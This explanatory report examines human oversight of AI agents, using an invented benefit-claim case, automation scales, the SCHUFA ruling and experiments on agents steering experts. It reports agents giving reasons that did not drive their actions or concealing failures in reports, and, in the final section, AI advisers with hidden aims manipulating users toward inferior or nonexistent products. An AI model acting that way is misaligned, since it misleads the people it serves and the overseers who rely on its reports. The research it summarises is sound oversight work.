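# Human oversight of AI agent recommendations: which decisions people should keep, and the skills needed to supervise agents

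## Background: AI agents and the people who supervise them

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools such as files, databases, email or payments. Organisations give agents work that caseworkers, claims handlers, loan officers and programmers used to do. The agent investigates a case, recommends an action and often carries it out. Human oversight is everything people do to monitor, approve, correct or stop such a system. The European Union's AI Act makes it a main safeguard. According to *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026), the Act expects overseers to spot anomalies, interpret the output, stay alert to their own tendency to over-trust it, and be able to intervene, reverse it or disregard it.

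That is a lot to ask of someone with a queue of cases, and it leaves two questions open. Which decisions should people make, and which can they leave to the agent? And what knowledge and skills does a supervisor (the person answerable for checking the agent's work and able to stop or correct it) need to catch mistakes?

### What makes a system an agent

There is no agreed definition of an AI agent, according to Singapore's government framework, quoted in *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026). The framework instead lists common features: agents plan and act with some independence, over multiple steps, towards a goal that the user sets. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) gives a tighter definition, in which an agent receives a task in ordinary language and carries out a sequence of actions, and a language model determines the choice, order and number of those actions during the work.

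That last condition separates an agent from ordinary office software. A payroll program also performs many steps, but a programmer fixed them in advance. Nobody can list all of an agent's steps beforehand, so Mitchell and colleagues argue that testing before launch cannot cover everything and that people have to assess the agent's work as it runs.

An agent works in a loop, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) divides into gathering context, taking an action and observing the outcome. The language model proposes each action, and the ordinary software around it, called the harness, executes the action and returns the result to the model.

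*How are AI agents used?* (2026) distinguishes two easily confused properties of an agent, its autonomy and its action space. Autonomy is how far the agent works without outside direction, and the action space is the set of actions its tools allow. For instance, ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive only if the user has enabled a tool that gives it access. An agent that can make payments but stops for permission before each one has a wide action space and little autonomy, while an agent that can only read files but never stops for permission has a narrow action space and a lot of autonomy. Whoever sets up an agent can adjust the two properties separately.

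### A benefit claim, from request to proposed outcome

In an invented case, Ruth Pell, a tenant who works in a school kitchen, applies to her council for help with the rent. The council pays this benefit to tenants whose income averaged £1,400 a month or less over the last three months. It doesn't count one-off arrears of pay (wages paid late for an earlier period). In May, Pell's employer paid her £330 it had owed her since the previous year. A caseworker opens the claim and gives the agent a one-line instruction to assess it and prepare the outcome. The agent then does the following.

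| Step | Action | Input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Open files | Claim form, tenancy agreement, three payslips | Rent, address, employer, monthly pay |
| 2 | Query the earnings database | Pell's reference number, March to May | £1,310, £1,290, £1,720 |
| 3 | Search the rulebook | "Income limit, rent support" | Limit of £1,400, averaged over three months |
| 4 | Run a calculation | The three monthly totals | Average of £1,440 |
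| 5 | Draft a letter | Template for refusals | Refusal: income £40 over the limit |
| 6 | Update the case record | Proposed outcome | "Refuse", awaiting approval |

The refusal is wrong. Without the arrears, Pell's average is £1,330, well under the limit. But the earnings database holds only monthly totals, the agent took only the totals from the payslips, and its rulebook search returned the paragraph on the limit but not the one on arrears. No step crashed, and the arithmetic in step 4 is correct.

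The table outlines a trace, the agent's step-by-step record of its reasoning, tool use and results. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* describes much the same thing as an execution path, a sequence of steps that each have an action type, an input and an output. It notes that what a step means for governance depends on the steps before it. In Pell's claim, for example, the calculation looks wrong only to someone who goes back to the May payslip.

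A real trace is far longer. Mitchell and colleagues say it includes the model's running commentary in natural language, the tools it selects, the exact arguments it passes to them, its plans, and its exchanges with other software modules. Some of these records are more trustworthy than others. The harness can log a database query and its result, but the model writes the commentary itself. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which agents gave reasons that had not driven their actions, or wrote reports that concealed failures. So if Pell's trace contained the sentence "I checked whether any income should be excluded", a supervisor would want to see a matching search next to it.

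### How capable agents are, and how widely people use them

The best-known measure of what AI agents can do comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, and is based on how long tasks take people. Testers time skilled people on a set of tasks, have an agent attempt the same tasks, and fit a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The agent's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. In March 2025 the best models had a time horizon of about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) puts public models at up to 27 hours, or more than three working days, by November 2026, and reports that the horizon was doubling about every 3.6 months. It used a new and harder set of tasks with checkable answers.

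The time horizon is easy to misread, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* mostly lists the ways. The horizon measures how hard a task is, not how long an agent runs unattended, and agents typically finish several times faster than people do. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and they are less messy than most jobs. They are also self-contained, so the fair comparison is with a new hire or a freelancer who has little background on the project.

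For a supervisor, METR's breakdown for one older model, GPT-5, may be the most useful detail. On tasks near its time horizon, the agent succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third, and gave mixed results on the rest. A coin-flip average can therefore hide tasks that the agent always gets wrong, and the length of a case is a poor guide to which those are. (Pell's claim would take a caseworker perhaps half an hour.)

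Agents also do less well on everyday work than the horizon suggests. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six leading models on tasks from the daily work of Epoch AI, a research group, and none met Epoch's standard for its employees. The models tended to rely on their first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work, which is a reason for caution about letting agents evaluate themselves. The closest figures for clerical jobs are in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement of a model that can fill in online forms and update customer records. The model scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, at roughly 40 minutes a task, which is remarkable by the standards of a year or two ago but still well short of a full score.

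Data on agent use are patchier, because most surveys cover AI in general. In a McKinsey survey of 1,719 people in 97 countries, cited in *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), nearly nine in ten respondents reported regular AI use in at least one business function, but that could mean a chatbot in the marketing department. Evidence about agents comes from Codex, OpenAI's agent product, which began as a tool for programmers. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (2026) found that Codex's active users grew more than fivefold in the first half of 2026, fastest among people outside software development. The share of individual users who had given it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. More than 10% of users ran three or more agents at once at some point each week, so each of them was responsible for several traces growing at the same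 time.

### The parties

Four parties have a stake in a case like Pell's. The developer built the agent. Often this is two firms, one that trained the language model and one that turned it into a benefits product. The deployer is the organisation that uses the agent, here the council. The supervisor is the caseworker, and the person affected is Pell.

The developer decides what the trace records and how the approval screen looks. The deployer decides how many claims the caseworker must clear in a day, what training she gets and whether anyone relieves her when she tires. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers, deployers and users should share oversight, but that nearly all of it now falls to users, who are told in product notices to "review" and "double-check" without being given the means. They also stress that the user now has two jobs, since the caseworker wants the agent to get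 through her queue and must also check its work. Pell is the only person who knows about the £330 without looking it up, but she sees neither the trace nor the calculation until the letter arrives.

### Levels and stages of automation

Engineers worked on this division of labour long before language models. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank, who were studying remotely operated undersea vehicles at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, drew up a scale of ten levels for sharing a choice between a human and a computer. In the condensed form that later researchers use, it runs roughly as follows:

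1. The computer gives no help, and the human does everything.
2. The computer offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out that suggestion if the human approves.
6. It gives the human a limited time to veto, then goes ahead.
7. It goes ahead and then informs the human.
8. It goes ahead and informs the human only on request.
9. It goes ahead and informs the human only if its own program calls for that.
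10. It chooses and acts without regard to the human.

Pell's claim sits at level 5. Suppose the council changed one setting, so that the letter goes out at five o'clock unless the caseworker objects. The agent, the trace and the screen would be the same, but the claim would now be at level 6, and a caseworker who was off sick that afternoon would have refused Pell by doing nothing. (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, in 2025, recast levels of this kind for AI agents as five roles for the user.)

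A single scale is limited because handling a case involves more than one kind of work. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens addressed this by splitting the work into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. They proposed that designers judge a given level of automation first by its effect on the human's performance (workload, awareness of the situation, complacency, loss of skill) and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a wrong action.

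| Stage | In Pell's claim | Little automation | Much automation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acquiring information | Payslips, earnings records, rules | The caseworker requests each document | The agent pulls every record it can reach |
| Analysing it | Average monthly income | The caseworker picks the figures and does the sum | The agent picks the figures and does the sum |
| Choosing | Grant, refuse or ask for more evidence | The agent lists the possible outcomes | The agent settles on one |
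| Acting | The letter and the payment | The caseworker writes and sends the letter | The agent sends the letter and closes the case |

Pell's council has almost completely automated acquiring and analysing information, and it requires human approval for choosing and acting. The mistake entered during the acquiring and analysing, and a caseworker who sees only "£1,440, limit £1,400, refuse" will approve the refusal because it follows correctly from the wrong number. Suppose a neighbouring council does the reverse, so that its caseworkers read the payslips and work out the income themselves, and the agent then applies the limit and sends the letter without asking anyone. The neighbour looks more reckless on the ten-level scale because its agent issues refusals without approval. But it would probably have paid Pell, because a caseworker would have seen the May payslip with the arrears on a separate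 line.

Automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without weighing the evidence against it, partly determines whether the caseworker in Pell's own council goes back to the payslip. Researchers usually sort the resulting errors into two kinds. In an error of commission, the person follows wrong advice despite having contrary evidence, as when the caseworker approves the refusal with the payslip open in front of her. In an error of omission, the person misses a problem because the machine didn't flag it, as when the caseworker never thinks to ask about arrears. Mitchell and colleagues list anchoring as a separate bias, in which people agree more readily with a system's answer if they see it before forming their own. The order of the screens in the council's software could therefore matter. Mitchell and colleagues also connect both biases to Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation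 that the more a system does by itself, the less prepared its operator is to step in.

Automation bias is hard for an observer to distinguish from reasonable trust. If the agent is right on 97 claims in 100, a caseworker who approves everything is also right on 97, and she works faster than a colleague who checks every payslip. The three wrong recommendations are formatted like the others, and their arithmetic looks just as tidy.

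## When an agent recommends and when it decides

At Ruth Pell's council, a caseworker must approve each refusal of a claim before the letter goes out, but by then the agent has already settled the income figure. If an auditor asked who refuses claims, the council would still answer that caseworkers do and that the agent only recommends.

A recommendation proposes a choice that takes effect only if a person adopts it. A decision is the choice that takes effect, whoever or whatever makes it. An action carries out a decision, for example by sending a letter or paying money. An agent can make a decision and leave the action to a person, as when it settles a claim and a clerk posts the letter. It can also carry out a person's decision, as when a caseworker rejects its draft denial and has it send a letter granting the claim.

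These definitions apply to each choice separately, and a single claim involves dozens of choices. The agent handling Pell's claim recommended refusing it, but it also decided what counted as Pell's income when it chose which figures to use. That choice took effect without anyone having to adopt it. When a supplier calls a product "advisory", the label usually describes only the last choice in the chain.

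### Formal and real authority

Economists have studied this problem in firms. In "Formal and Real Authority in Organizations" (1997), Philippe Aghion and Jean Tirole distinguished formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. In their model, a boss and a subordinate must choose among projects, some of them disastrous, and each may or may not find out what the projects are worth. If the boss finds out, she picks the one she likes best. If only the subordinate does, he proposes one and she accepts it, because choosing without information is dangerous and his interests overlap enough with hers. If the boss becomes informed with probability *E* and the subordinate with probability *e*, the subordinate has real authority with probability (1 − *E*) × *e*, even though the boss always keeps formal authority.

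A benefits agent in the subordinate's place nearly always produces a proposal, so *e* is close to 1 and the agent's share of real authority is roughly 1 − *E*. If a caseworker has time to work out the income herself on one claim in ten, the agent in effect decides the other nine. The council could change that ratio by changing her caseload, without changing the agent. Aghion and Tirole list overload and urgency among the things that shift real authority to subordinates.

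In November 2026, the management scholar Nicolai Foss applied the distinction to AI agents in the essay "The Illusion of 'a Human in the Loop'?". Heil (2026), in *The Human-in-the-Loop Illusion*, quotes or paraphrases Foss's caution that agents are not subordinates with incentives in the usual sense. This affects part of the model, because a boss trusts a subordinate because of shared interests, while a caseworker trusts software mostly because of its record. It doesn't change the basic point that whoever holds the information tends to control the outcome. Foss doesn't treat this control as bad in itself, because an agent may steer people towards better assumptions than their own.

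Real authority can also shift without anyone deciding that it should. Arthur Sidney, a lawyer whose paper features in Legal Theory Blog's *Sidney on Who Can Stop the Machine?* (2026), calls this gradual transfer "authority drift". A council might introduce an agent and give caseworkers plenty of time to check its recommendations, then find that it is usually right and cut that time each year, while the caseworkers' job description stays the same.

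### Five roles for the user

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) offers a more detailed vocabulary, which sorts agents by the role their design gives the user. It describes five versions of an agent with the same model, tools and request, which is for a report on the economic impact of generative AI in the United States. The last column below applies these user roles to a benefit claim.

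| Role | What the person keeps | In a benefit claim |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | The plan and the judgement calls; the agent helps on request or offers suggestions | The caseworker runs the assessment and asks the agent to add up figures |
| Collaborator | A share of the work, and the power to edit the plan or take over any step | The caseworker works out the income while the agent checks the tenancy |
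| Consultant | Expertise, preferences and direction; she can pause the agent and request changes but may be unable to edit its work | The agent asks which payments count as income, then does the assessment |
| Approver | Sign-off on consequential actions, and help when the agent gets stuck | The agent prepares a refusal and asks for permission to send it |
| Observer | A log to read and an emergency off-switch | The agent refuses the claim and closes it |

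A person loses most of her influence over the content when she goes from consultant to approver, and which role she has can depend on how the agent phrases a question. In an example from Feng and colleagues, an agent might ask a consultant what she wants from the report, but ask an approver only to confirm the casual, bullet-pointed document it has already chosen. Pell's agent treats the caseworker as an approver. If it had asked her whether any of May's pay belonged to an earlier period, she would have had to look at the payslip.

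Feng and colleagues recommend the approver role for work with many low-stakes decisions. They see the operator role as better suited to high-stakes work that needs expertise, and refusing someone help with the rent is surely closer to high-stakes work. They also leave open how to stop a disengaged approver from rubber-stamping.

Their central claim is that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability, so a very capable agent can still have an operator. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a method for sorting a company's agents by risk, adopts their five roles and calls for stricter controls for more autonomous agents.

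The roles are a limited guide to who decides, though, because they describe an agent's design. Feng and colleagues point out that an agent that can earn money on its own poses much the same risk as one that needs only a simple approval to do it. Their definition of a user also includes other AI agents, so an "approver" need not be a person. When Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) piloted a survey of software developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*, participants struggled to place themselves among the five roles, and the researchers switched to a plain scale from close supervision to independent work. In the final survey of 203 developers, reported autonomy varied much more from one developer to another than from one activity to another, which suggests that how much an agent decides depends a good deal on who is using it.

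### A test for who decides

An agent's output is only a recommendation if the person receiving it could choose otherwise. To do that, she needs to see other options, have some information from sources besides the agent, have enough time to use it, and face no penalty for disagreeing. If any of these is missing, the agent has in effect decided, even if its output is labeled a recommendation.

The test works best on a particular mistake. To reject the refusal, Pell's caseworker has to open the May payslip, notice the line for arrears, know that the rules exclude it, redo the average and record why she disagreed. The payslip is independent information only for someone who knows the rule, which is why Foss lists expertise as a separate condition. A second approver who read the same summary would add little. The time needed is also easy to estimate. If the council allows four minutes a claim,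 the caseworker cannot do all this often.

Penalties are less visible, because few managers would threaten anyone for overruling software and the penalty is more often paperwork. Legal Theory Blog's *Smith on Artificial Agency and the Surrender of Human Agency* (2026) presents an essay in which the law professor Thomas Smith describes institutions that demand a justification only from people who depart from a recommendation. A comment box that appears only when the caseworker clicks "reject" has that effect. If the council also counts the claims she clears, the time she spends writing the comment lowers her total.

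Official bodies have been moving towards similar conditions. In September 2026 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights concluded that a reviewer must be informed and independent enough to reach an objective view, and that the mere presence of a person is not enough. *Human rights in the loop* (Crick, 2026) adds that the reviewer needs permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available. According to the World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026), European data protection regulators reject token reviews and want a reviewer with the authority to overrule the system and the knowledge to weigh the data.

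One objection is that the test is too broad. Ministers sign papers that officials drafted, so by this test the officials often decide. That conclusion seems right, and Aghion and Tirole said the same about firms. The test identifies who has real authority, but whether they should have it is a separate question.

### Lists, defaults, sorting and buried choices

An agent can make decisions even when it only provides a ranked list. *The autonomy paradox* (World Economic Forum, 2026), by technology executive Tony Bader, describes a recruiter who approves the final choice from an AI-generated shortlist after the system has settled which candidates deserve attention. Suppose 200 people applied and the agent listed ten. The recruiter chooses among those ten, but the agent has already rejected the other 190, because no person has to approve their rejection before it takes effect. A link to the full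 list helps only if the recruiter has time to open it and knows what to look for.

When an agent's proposal takes effect unless someone objects, the agent decides under the definitions used here, and the person holds a veto. That veto may still give the person more authority than having to approve each proposal. A caseworker who receives ten proposed refusals on Monday, with the payslips attached, and has until Friday to stop them has more authority than a colleague who must approve or reject eighty a day. But her veto protects only the claimants whose files she opens, and the council's records may not show which ones she opened.

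A person's complete freedom to decide can also be irrelevant if she never sees the case in question. Imagine that a council lets its agent settle straightforward claims and pass the doubtful 5% to a caseworker, who has all afternoon for them. She passes the test on every claim she sees, but she would probably not see Pell's, because the agent found nothing doubtful in it. The agent's sorting determines which claims a person examines, so it is more useful to ask whether anyone could have pulled Pell's claim out of the other 95%.

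An agent's report can also hide the choices behind its findings. The finding that an advice service cut rent arrears by 8% depends on which tenants the analysis left out and whom it compared the rest with. An agent may settle both in two lines of code. A director who reads the finding can accept or reject it, but she can't see what figure another reasonable method would have produced. Even the analyst who works with the agent may not be choosing freely. In the trial behind Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), professionals mostly adopted whichever option the researchers had told the agent to favour.

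Checking doesn't always help, because people tend to check what the agent shows them. Heil describes a workshop on Copilot, Microsoft's AI assistant, where users verified that an answer had sources. Nobody had updated those sources in 2026, but the users didn't ask whether anyone had.

### An agent that cannot move money

At Arca, a wealth management company, AI agents analyse and propose, while human advisers handle trades and every other movement of money. Its lead AI engineer, Aman Singh, explained the arrangement in an interview for Latent Space's *Agents Prompt People*. He calls the restrictions on the agents "fully deterministic", meaning that fixed code enforces them and the model has no discretion. The agents do most of the background work on jobs that can take up to ten days and involve many handoffs, and Singh says they prompt people more than people prompt them. A memory system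 tracks what has happened for each client, what comes next and who is responsible for it.

PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won’t Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that large US banks set a similar limit in October 2026, letting outside agents see a customer's accounts but not move money on their own.

Restricting an agent's tools determines who acts, but not who decides. An agent without a payment tool cannot pay anyone, however persuasive or confused it becomes, and Neely (2026), in *The agent can prepare the decision without owning it (Arca)*, rightly admires a boundary that doesn't depend on anyone staying attentive day after day. But the person who acts may still be "deciding inside a frame the agent built", as Neely puts it. When a client owes tax, for example, the agent maps where the client's money sits and prepares a plan to fund the bill, and the adviser reviews, adjusts and executes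 it. If the plan sells one fund and leaves out another that would have cost the client less to sell, the adviser has to think of the second fund herself.

The adviser may also lack independent information, because the agents contribute to the client memory. If she checks a plan against that memory, she may be comparing the agent's work with the agent's own notes. But she can adjust the plan before she executes it, which gives her more control than Pell's caseworker has over a prepared letter. Neely also cautions that these are the company's own claims and that nobody has verified the performance. It would be useful to know how often advisers make substantive changes to a plan, and what they base those changes on.

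### SCHUFA: when a score is a decision

In December 2023 the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on whether a credit score is a decision or only an input to one. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is better known as SCHUFA, after the German credit agency. SCHUFA calculates the probability that a person will repay a loan by placing her in a group of people with similar characteristics and assuming that she will behave as they did.

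A lender turned down a woman, called OQ in the court papers, after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held on her and to erase entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and outlined its method, but it cited trade secrecy and would not disclose which facts went into the score or how they were weighted. It added that its customers made the actual contract decisions. OQ complained to the data protection commissioner of Hesse in 2018, lost in 2020, and appealed to the Administrative Court in Wiesbaden, which referred the question to the CJEU.

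The question depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" that has legal effects for them or affects them to a similar degree. The word "solely" had long been a concern, according to *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR*, a note from the London barristers' chambers Cloisters. Read literally, the word seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by putting a person at the end of the process.

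Article 22 applies only when there is a decision, it rests solely on automated processing, and it significantly affects the person. The CJEU found that the score met all three conditions. The GDPR does not define "decision", and the judges read the word broadly enough to cover the result of a calculation. Nobody disputed that SCHUFA produced the score automatically. The effect was significant because, as the Wiesbaden court had found, banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan application when the score is insufficient. The judges concluded that producing a score is already an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it.

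They backed this up by arguing that if only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, splitting the process between two firms would remove the protection. SCHUFA would owe OQ no explanation of the logic behind her score, because it had decided nothing. The lender might owe her one but generally couldn't give it, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

The ruling made such scoring unlawful unless an exception applies. Article 22 allows automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards, or to which the person explicitly consents. The safeguards include the right to have a human intervene, to give one's own view and to contest the result. The lawyer Boardman points out in *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions* that these duties now fall on the credit agency as well as the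 lender. According to the National Law Review, the CJEU left the Wiesbaden court to decide whether German law provides a valid exception. That court had already expressed doubts because the German statute regulates the use of scores, not their production.

In February 2025, the CJEU again considered the trade secrecy issue that had blocked OQ, this time in a case about the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit assessment. The judges held that she was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data, and that a formula alone was not enough. If the agency claims trade secrecy, it must show the material to a regulator or court, which weighs the competing interests.

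SCHUFA's reach beyond credit agencies is less certain. The judgment sets no threshold for "strongly", and it relied on a finding that low scores almost always led to refusal. The loophole argument also depends on there being two firms. If a German town ran an agent like the one in Pell's case, the agent and the caseworker would belong to the same organisation, and the town could not claim ignorance of its own system. The agent's proposed refusals might still fall under the broader reasoning that an automated result with a determining role is itself a decision, but the judges did not have to consider such a case.

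The CJEU's approach also differs from the practical test. The court looked at how closely refusals followed scores, but that pattern would be the same for a loan officer who checks every file and finds the score sound as for one who never looks. The practical test distinguishes the two officers, but an applicant is unlikely to find out which one handled her file, whereas a regulator can apply the court's approach by counting refusals.

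## How strongly an agent's recommendation steers an expert

An experimenter can test whether a recommendation changes people's minds by setting it at random, which counting refusals can't establish. If people's choices change with the recommendation, it is steering them, even if they believe they decided independently. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, used this method in the trial with professionals mentioned earlier, which it published in October 2026.

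### The Greenfields trial

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference to advise Greenfields, a fictional farming cooperative. Causal inference is the part of statistics that tries to establish whether a programme made a difference or whether the people who joined would have done well anyway. About 40% of the cooperative's members had signed up for an advisory service, and the board wanted to know whether to extend it to every farm or end it. The service had to raise productivity by roughly 3–4% to be worth keeping, but the board didn't define productivity.

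Each analyst worked for about an hour with Claude Code, an agent that writes and runs code, and had to make four choices of method. Turner (2026) lists the options in *AI advice and expert judgment*. The percentages in the last column come from a Chinese news report, 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026).

| Choice | One option | The other option | Analysts who chose what the agent favoured |
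|---|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost | 92% |
| Weighting | Every farm counts equally | Farms count by how much they produce | 90% |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment | 82% |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | The full membership | 81% |

Difference-in-differences compares how much the enrolled farms improved after joining with how much the others improved over the same period. Levels adjustment compares the two groups' productivity directly and corrects for known differences between them. A competent statistician could defend either option, both here and in the other three choices. But each choice could shift the estimate by several percentage points, enough to determine whether it meets the board's threshold.

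For each analyst, a coin flip decided which option the agent would lean towards on each choice, and a fifth flip decided which final recommendation it would favour. The agent had hidden instructions to treat the lean as its own view, raise it when the analysis reached that point, and make the strongest honest case for it. It was not allowed to lie, invent data or hide awkward results, and it could change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. None of the analysts suspected that the agent's views were assigned.

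### What the analysts did

Across the four choices of method, the analysts followed the agent's lean 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. A coin flip determined which way the agent leaned. The main measure, the flip rate, is how much more often people chose an option when the agent leaned towards it than when it leaned away. It was 72 percentage points (95% confidence interval 60 to 83), which corresponds to choosing an option 86% of the time when the agent leaned towards it and 14% when it leaned away. Assuming nobody chose an option just to oppose the agent, its lean decided about 72% of the choices. In the other 28%, the analysts would have chosen the same option either way, and the agent's lean matched their choice half the time by chance.

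Most analysts had not stated a preference before they heard the agent's view, but in 38 cases they had. These analysts switched 60% of the time when the agent disagreed with them, compared with 6% when it agreed. One of these analysts had spent more than 40 minutes reading the background material and writing a detailed plan before opening the agent. The agent built the model and then argued for changing two of the choices in the plan, and the analyst accepted in a one-line reply.

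The agent's lean on the final recommendation had less effect. When the agent favoured extending the service, 54% of analysts recommended extending it, compared with 36% when the agent favoured ending it. In the registered analysis, the effect was 17 points (p = 0.069). If the lean had no effect, a gap at least that large would occur by chance about 7% of the time, which misses the usual 5% cut-off for statistical significance. The researchers also checked whether the agent could get analysts to recommend a policy that conflicted with their own estimate. That effect was 23 points, also not statistically significant. With only 50 people, neither result rules out a sizeable effect.

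The analysts had little control over the recommendation, because by the time they wrote it, their estimate either cleared the threshold or didn't. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues found that the four coin flips on method were enough to predict 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The agent influenced the outcome mostly through the choice of measure, weights and comparison, where the analysts had formal authority but the agent held much of the real authority.

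### What the analysts said afterwards

After the task, the analysts explained why they had chosen each option over the alternative, without being able to reread their conversation with the agent. They remembered most of their choices correctly. In their explanations, 77% repeated arguments the agent had made, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent. When asked whose recommendation it was, 52% rated it as more their own than the agent's. Analysts who had followed every lean were about as confident (an average of 71 on a scale from 0 to 100) as those who had resisted at least once (73).

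The analysts' silence about the agent is weak evidence that they deceived themselves. An analyst who found an argument convincing would naturally repeat it, and she was asked why she chose yield per hectare, not who suggested it. The researchers leave open whether people were persuaded or simply went along. Either way, a manager who reads a well-argued justification for a method can't tell from it whether the analyst ever considered the other one.

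Experts denied outside influence well before AI agents existed. The Transmitter, a neuroscience news site, describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents and undergraduates property listings with manipulated asking prices. The estate agents had seven to nine years of experience on average, but the asking price influenced their valuations as much as it did the undergraduates'. The students admitted this, while most of the estate agents insisted they had relied on the property and their own judgement.

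This is another example of anchoring. In *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), the German site KIberblick applies the idea to the Greenfields trial but notes a difference. On 77% of the choices, the agent gave its view before the analyst had taken a position, and many analysts probably had no opinion yet. So the agent was often supplying a first opinion, with reasons, rather than changing an existing one.

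### Why "over-reliance" doesn't fit

Researchers usually study this by giving people advice that is sometimes wrong. Over-reliance is accepting wrong advice, under-reliance is rejecting right advice, and appropriate reliance is accepting advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. All three definitions require a known right answer. Ruth Pell's claim has one because the rules exclude her arrears, so a caseworker who approves the refusal is over-relying on the agent.

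Greenfields has no such answer. An analyst who accepts either yield per hectare or yield per unit of cost on the agent's advice has made no mistake. Accuracy scores would therefore reveal no problem, even though the coin toss that decided which measure the agent favored had also settled most of the analysis. Herdağdelen and colleagues instead measured whether the choice would have been different if the agent had favored the other measure. This can only be measured across a group, because each analyst met only one version of the agent and nobody can say whether a particular analyst would have chosen differently with the other.

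Advice could also be judged against the person's own values. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), each participant met three advisers built from a profile of the participant's values and considered eight everyday dilemmas. One adviser matched both the decision those values favour and the reasons for it, another matched only the decision, and the third matched only the reasons. Participants then said which adviser they would consult, which they would let draft a message, and which they would let act for them. This approach suits personal dilemmas better than farm statistics, because few people have settled values about how to weight a large farm. But a public body's stated priorities can play a similar role. If the Greenfields board mainly cares about its members' running costs, yield per hectare is a poor measure, and an analyst could have learned this by asking the board.

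### Limits and counter-evidence

The agent in the trial was told to defend a position. One without that instruction might present its case less firmly, so the 72 points may overstate the effect in ordinary use. But ordinary agents aren't neutral. When the researchers ran the agent without an assigned position, it picked the same five options in 91% of runs. Picking an option isn't the same as arguing for it, but an analyst who lets the agent work without intervening would usually end up with those five.

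The trial used one task and synthetic data, and the analysts were new to farming. Nearly a third had two years or less of professional experience in analysis. People working in their own field, on a question whose outcome affects them, may hold firmer views. However, according to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), another Chinese report on the trial, research experience, education, self-rated expertise and trust in AI made no reliable difference to how far people followed the agent. A sample of 50 is too small to settle whether these factors matter, but the result does not support the idea that senior staff are safe from being steered.

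The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started. Registering late weakens the safeguard against choosing an analysis to suit the data, but it is hard to see how this could have produced an effect of 72 points.

A more serious objection is that deferring may have been sensible. If both options are defensible, an analyst loses little by taking the agent's and spending the time on something else. The agent was also useful. Reviewers who didn't know which analysts had used it found serious flaws in 3 of the 50 analyses done with the agent and in 6 of the 11 that other analysts did without it. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it.

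That comparison favours Anthropic's product, but it is the weakest in the study because the 11 chose to work alone. They may have been less skilled or less practised with current tools, and moving two or three of them from one column to the other would change the result considerably. Still, banning the agent would not necessarily produce better analyses. (How well supervisors catch agents' programming errors is a separate question.) The objection is also less persuasive when the choice of method decides the outcome. Whether Greenfields should judge the service by its enrolled farms or its whole membership depends partly on whom the service is for, and the board might reasonably expect a person to have thought about that.

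### An adviser with a hidden aim

The Greenfields agent was honest about the data and had no stake in the result. A month earlier, Sahand Sabour, June Liu and 14 colleagues had published an experiment in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* (PNAS) in which some advisers worked against the user. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) reports that the 233 participants considered financial or emotional problems, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to handle a fight with a close friend. Each problem had four options, one designed to suit the person's circumstances best. The inferior products included one that didn't exist and one that locked the buyer into a subscription.

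Participants rated the options before and after talking with an AI adviser for at least ten turns. One type of adviser was neutral. A second had hidden instructions that awarded it 100 points if the user ended up preferring a particular inferior option, 50 for either of the other inferior options, and nothing for the best. A third had the same aim and was also given a set of established influence tactics.

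The advisers with a hidden aim multiplied the odds that a participant would prefer the inferior option by roughly five to eight. The shift was as large as 38 percentage points on financial problems and 20 on emotional ones. Between 76% and 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, depending on the adviser and the type of problem, compared with 97.5% for the neutral adviser on financial problems and 87.2% on emotional ones. Adding the influence tactics did not reliably increase the effect. Some participants, unlike anyone at Greenfields, said without being asked that they suspected an ulterior motive.

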